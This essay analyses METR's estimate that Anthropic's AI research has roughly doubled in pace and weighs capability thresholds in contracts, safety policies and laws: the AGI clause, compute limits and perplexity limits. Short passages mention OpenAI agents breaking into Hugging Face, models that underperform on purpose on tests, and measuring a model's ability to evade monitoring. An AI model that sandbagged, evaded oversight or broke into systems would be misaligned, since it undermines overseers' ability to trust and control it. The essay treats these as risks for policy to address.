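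Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output is then

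(code produced)^0.5 × (other work done)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Amdahl's law gives a lower answer. If half the work becomes eight times as fast, the whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. The two answers differ because Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs code and other work in the same proportions as before. Under that assumption, researchers could at most have doubled their code output, because even if coding took no time, the other work would limit them to twice as many projects. Their output rose eightfold, so they must now use much more code for each hour of other work.

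Kwa's result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, which the elasticity σ measures:

| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move on to that work as soon as coding gets quicker, so only an enormous gain in coding speed could explain the eightfold rise. A smaller gain explains it if code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend most of the day coding.

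The weakest assumption is that a line of code is as valuable as it was before. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is equally wordy, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up important code less than unimportant code, which reduces the estimated increase in researcher output to between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold. Researchers may also write programs they hardly need because it has become easy and fun. His central estimate is about 2.5-fold, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

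Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity would overstate how much research as a whole speeds up, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research requires making them 3.5 times as productive. So one company could truthfully report eight times as much code, researchers nearly three times as productive, and research not quite twice as fast.

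### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment measured the pace of progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

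METR also saw forecasts for a future model, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and scores for unreleased models. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025:

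| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Based on all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

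Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the usual pace before and after it. The unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's own staff had not expected a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

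The 1.4 in the last row is more troubling. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were misleading, some of the apparent acceleration comes from comparing against an unreliable baseline.

The strongest of the four measures shares a weakness with the first, because METR measured the pace with benchmark scores. If the pace doubles, models gain twice as many points per year on the index, but their usefulness may not grow twice as fast. The top of the scale is especially hard to measure because many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their later update on public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

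### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR had the right to disclose those redactions. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

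Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This finding bears directly on the dispute about computing power for experiments, but the analysis behind it is redacted. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together.

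Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. One METR employee declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed the offer and had the employee's work reviewed by a colleague without that conflict.

An earlier episode shows why outside access is still valuable. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said it was plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*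 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If this means 80% of the increase in pace, a pace of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It called the judgement substantially uncertain, and most of the evidence behind it is redacted.

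Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that computing power for experiments, not training, is what should be ruled out as a cause of the acceleration. A company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of software progress requires researchers to become 3.5 times as productive if computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, but only twice as productive if that computing power is also double the trend. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such an expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

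Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also caused the expansion. But only the gain from labour counts when predicting an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of computers. Tadepalli's objection therefore weakens that prediction more than it weakens METR's account of the past year.

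Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, accepts its result but draws a much more dramatic conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) attributes improvements in models to both better software and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half of the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, tripling its rate without more computing power requires a ninefold increase in labour. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Cotra estimates that the required increase is about fourfold to ninefold. She then raises her estimate to perhaps tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

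Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra says fits her estimate surprisingly well. This agreement is only weak evidence for her estimate, because staff estimates have been too high before and her calculation magnifies any error in its starting figure. If progress has become 1.4 times as fast, as METR estimates when it includes all developers, software has to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the same reasoning gives a labour gain of about three times.

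### Whether AI research needs general ability

AI could speed up research this much while doing only some of the work, but doing all of it may require something closer to general ability. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research draws on a broad set of skills. If they are right, a system that could do the whole job could probably do many other jobs too, and the ability to automate AI research would not be a narrow one that arrives long before other abilities.

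Anthropic's June account gives them some support. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

Weak judgement could also make repeated attempts much less useful. In mathematics, a proof checker can filter out invalid proofs, but a model that couldn't tell which of two analyses was better would have no such filter.

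In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

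The company also tested judgement more directly, by asking models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model five months earlier, scored 51%. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Taken at face value, these results imply that a model would beat the researcher on most decisions only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor.

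Anthropic replies that AI research rarely advances through great ideas, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good reason to think research can speed up a great deal while people still choose its direction. It is a less convincing reason to think good judgement hardly matters, because the invention of the transformer may account for a large part of past software progress.

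Claude can write more than 80% of a company's code and still lack the judgement to do an engineer's whole job, which also includes deciding what the code should do and reviewing it. Work that is mostly right can save an engineer who can spot the errors a lot of time, but it can be useless to someone who can't.

Whether AI research needs general ability depends on how much of the research AI has to do. To speed it up, AI must be good at the parts that take the most time, chiefly programming and running experiments. It could replace the researchers only if it had every essential skill, including judgement about which problems matter, where Anthropic says people still have an advantage. Those skills cover a broad range, but a narrower one than most definitions of AGI require.

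### What would show full automation

Speed alone can't show that AI has taken over the research. If people still did 5% of the work, research could go up to 20 times as fast, yet it would stop if they left. Conversely, a fully automated laboratory with few computers might work more slowly than a human team. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

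The direct test is to compare AI systems working alone with researchers using the same systems. A company could give both groups the same computing power and time to build a better model, without telling the AI systems working alone which ideas to try. If those systems produced equally good models over several generations, the researchers would no longer be contributing to progress. A single success would be weaker evidence, because the systems might be finishing a plan that people had already worked out.

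Few companies would run an experiment this expensive to settle the question, but their ordinary records could provide partial evidence. Companies could record how often staff reject or redirect an AI system's choice of experiment, and whether the overruled choices would have turned out worse than the staff's. They could also check whether progress slows when researchers are on holiday. As automation nears completion, hiring more researchers should stop affecting the pace of progress, which should depend only on computing power and how well the AI systems use it.

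## Writing a capability threshold into a contract, safety policy or law

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a contract, company policy or law requires something to happen. Payments may stop, for example, or a company may have to add safeguards before it releases a model. Anyone drafting or judging a threshold can ask four questions about it:

- Can anyone measure whether a system has reached it?
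- Can a company game it, by changing the measurement without changing what the system can do?
- Does it trigger before the harm it should prevent?
- Who decides whether it has triggered?

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence covered only the technology that OpenAI developed before reaching AGI. OpenAI used the definition of AGI in its charter, which compares AI with people on most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

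This gave the decision to one of the two parties with money at stake. Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's newest systems, and the definition included no test Microsoft could use to prove the declaration wrong. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a 2023 hypothetical by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI hands its investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye", and they have "no legal recourse" because they agreed to those terms.

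The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn about $100 billion in profits. Profit is much easier to measure than "most economically valuable work" but a poor indicator of ability. A company could earn that much by showing advertisements beside a modest chatbot, while a system that could automate AI research might earn very little in its first few months.

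Microsoft and OpenAI revised the clause in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (Ticong, 2025, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*). A declaration also mattered less under the new agreement, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification by the panel would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and could have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods before 2030. The panel was a better answer to who decides, but its members would still have had to work out whether "most" work means jobs, hours or wages.

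They never had to, because the companies dropped the clause six months later. Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, but under the new terms this did not change what either company owed the other.

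Dates work well here because the companies mainly needed to know how long the licence and the payments would last. Nobody can manipulate or dispute when 2032 begins. But a safety rule can't rely on a date, since a dangerous system might appear well before it.

### Company thresholds for AI research

AI developers' safety policies use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without such safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. An evaluator can test for part of this ability by having novices attempt a simulated version of the task, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

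Thresholds for AI research are harder to test because they concern either a whole job or the pace of a whole company. The three leading American developers have used both kinds:

| Company | Threshold on what AI can do | Threshold on pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 policy) | Work as a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
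| Google DeepMind (2025 policy) | Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Anthropic | Automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher (2025 policy) | AI-accelerated progress, whether observed or expected (2026 policy) |

OpenAI's policy calls its research-scientist test a leading indicator and its pace test a lagging one. The pace test is easier to measure, but it triggers late. If OpenAI needs three months to confirm that research is going five times as fast, its models will by then have improved as much as they used to in 15 months.

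Anthropic has tracked its pace of progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This measure has the same weakness, because a change in the trend becomes clear only after the company has trained several models. A faster trend also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two* recounts that Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to human research but could not publish the evidence. If the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, a company can accept that progress has sped up and still deny that it has met the threshold.

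Allowing expected acceleration to count makes the threshold trigger earlier. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic wrote, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders can't check those expectations without Anthropic's forecasts, many of which METR saw but couldn't publish. Anthropic has a reason to be careful in the filing, since American law makes companies liable for false statements to investors. But a company selling shares may also benefit from telling investors that it expects rapid progress.

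It is hard to tell what the threshold changed. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Neither step is known to have followed from the threshold, so neither can be treated as evidence that the policy worked.

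A policy can avoid this uncertainty by attaching a specific consequence to the threshold. For example, someone can check whether a company has kept the promise "Above this level, we will wait 14 days before using a model for research." A company that only has to announce that it has met a threshold gives up very little.

### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers often combine a loose description of generality with a number that is easy to check. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above that level doesn't count if it can only transcribe speech.

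The EU AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission but can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more heavily on a compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish safety information about new frontier models and report serious incidents involving them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

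Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The first stage of training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 300 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below California's limit. A regulator can check this estimate against the developer's records without defining intelligence.

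Such a limit can miss many capable models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, including some at the frontier. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting the later stages of training wouldn't bring those models above the limit. A reply to that post points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having exceeded the limit. The law may therefore cover a company's strongest model while missing others that would have led the field a few months earlier.

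Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argues that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations has already left a serious incident outside the rules. His example, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports, is the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending a rule that would probably burden it more than its rivals, although it can't see how much compute they use.

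Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. If developers need one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same ability, as Epoch AI estimated, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. A fixed threshold therefore needs regular revision even if no developer tries to evade it, and each revision covers more small developers whose models may be harmless.

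The same problem affects international agreements to monitor large computer clusters. backslashN describes a plan in which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous models need less and less compute, inspectors will eventually have to watch ordinary data centres as well.

### Bills that define superintelligence

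Some proposed laws describe the feared system directly. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three properties, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments.
- It can match or exceed people's cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
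- It could potentially change itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

A system that only matches people at most tasks could satisfy the middle condition, so this "superintelligence" is close to what others call AGI. A public statement the following month called for a ban on developing superintelligence but used a much higher threshold, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Two lawmakers could therefore agree to ban superintelligence but have very different systems in mind.

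The wording about self-modification is also hard to apply, because many programs can change their own settings and a court would have to decide when such changes "might plausibly" escape control. The bill's main testing duty does not rely on this definition. It applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would miss many of the same models as SB 53.

### Perplexity as a common limit

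In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes overall, relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended eight days earlier.

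Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose two models read "The ferry leaves Bergen at noon" and, after "The ferry", give these probabilities to each word that actually comes next:

| Next word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| leaves | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bergen | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| at | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| noon | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2** |

The perplexity is 1 divided by the fourth root of the product of the four probabilities. For model A, the product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. On average, model A is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words, and model B is as uncertain as someone choosing between two. Better prediction also lets a computer store the text in less space, because likely words need shorter codes. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of AI's abilities come from training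 a predictor of this kind on a very large amount of data.

Researchers usually report the *loss*, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, OpenAI measures the loss on company code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

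Such small changes can come quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Reaching a limit set 0.06 below the current loss would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the sudden change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

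### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's losses. He values the measure for research but raises three objections to using it as a limit. Kaplan objects first that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards good results. He compared losses with scores on AECI, the index METR used to measure Anthropic's pace. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

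| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have reflected almost none of the progress made in that time.

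His next objection is that a company can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing one but could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to halve the probability of every correct token and spread the other half over nonsense. That adds about 0.69 to the loss, so a model at 0.76 would appear worse than GPT-3.5, and the company could reverse the change afterwards. Auditors could catch this by reading the training code and trying to recover the hidden ability. They would find it harder to tell whether a company had changed its tokens or training method to evade the limit or for an ordinary engineering reason.

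Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares this worry but thinks Kaplan takes his measurements of alignment too literally.

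Given these objections, a limit on perplexity alone would be inadequate. Pachocki had already largely accepted this when he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan also considers loss a far better measure of ability than total training compute, which existing laws use. He would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

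In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit could slow progress. Among models whose weights anyone can download, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

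Larsen and his colleagues also note that under most ways of slowing AI down, researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit prevented companies from using them fully. If training methods improved sixfold a year, a company that kept to the limit for a year could then train a model as if it had six times the compute. Someone could also steal the methods and use them sooner. Larsen and his colleagues still support the proposal because a delay gives people time to improve safeguards and the rules can become stricter later, but they would prefer that it also limit new training methods.

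### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI's ability relative to people, which perplexity doesn't measure. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody considers superintelligent. A company could relate perplexity to human ability by checking which jobs models can do at each level of perplexity, but it would then need the tests of ability that perplexity was supposed to replace.

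Particular dangers are also hard to predict from perplexity. As Mowshowitz reports, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can say afterwards that mathematical discoveries began at about 0.76, but nobody knows at what figure something important will happen next. Any limit therefore needs a margin of unknown size.

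The proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen if one didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is accurate for now, but would be too harsh if companies agreed on numbers.

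For now each company measures its loss on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. A difference of 0.05 between OpenAI and Anthropic could simply mean that one company's code is more repetitive. Larsen and his colleagues think an outside organisation could easily build a shared test. The organisation would have to keep the test secret, because otherwise a company could train on it or deliberately do badly.

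### Choosing what to measure

The main options differ most in when they trigger and in how easily a company can get round them:

| Threshold on | Measurement | Ways round it | When it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Difficult, because people disagree about the tasks | Choosing the tasks that suit you | Possibly after a dangerous narrow ability |
| Training compute | Easy from the developer's records | More efficient training | Before training begins |
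| Perplexity | Easy in one company, but not between companies | Making the loss look worse, or more reinforcement learning | After pretraining |
| A particular ability | Expensive, and different for each danger | Testing carelessly, or a model that underperforms on purpose | Before release, if the test leaves a margin |

Generality is useful for deciding which products a broad law covers, since few people would want rules for chatbots to apply to chess programs. It is a poor trigger for emergency safeguards, because a system could help someone attack a power grid while failing at most office work. A threshold on the dangerous ability itself is a better trigger. A compute threshold can then determine which developers have to test for that ability, as long as a regulator can add models that fall below it. The EU's rules already work roughly this way.

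A capability threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a policy requires new safeguards when the pace of progress doubles, and the evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic, which has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. Because the interval includes 2, the result triggers the safeguards if the company has to show that the pace hasn't doubled, but not if the evaluator has to show that it has.
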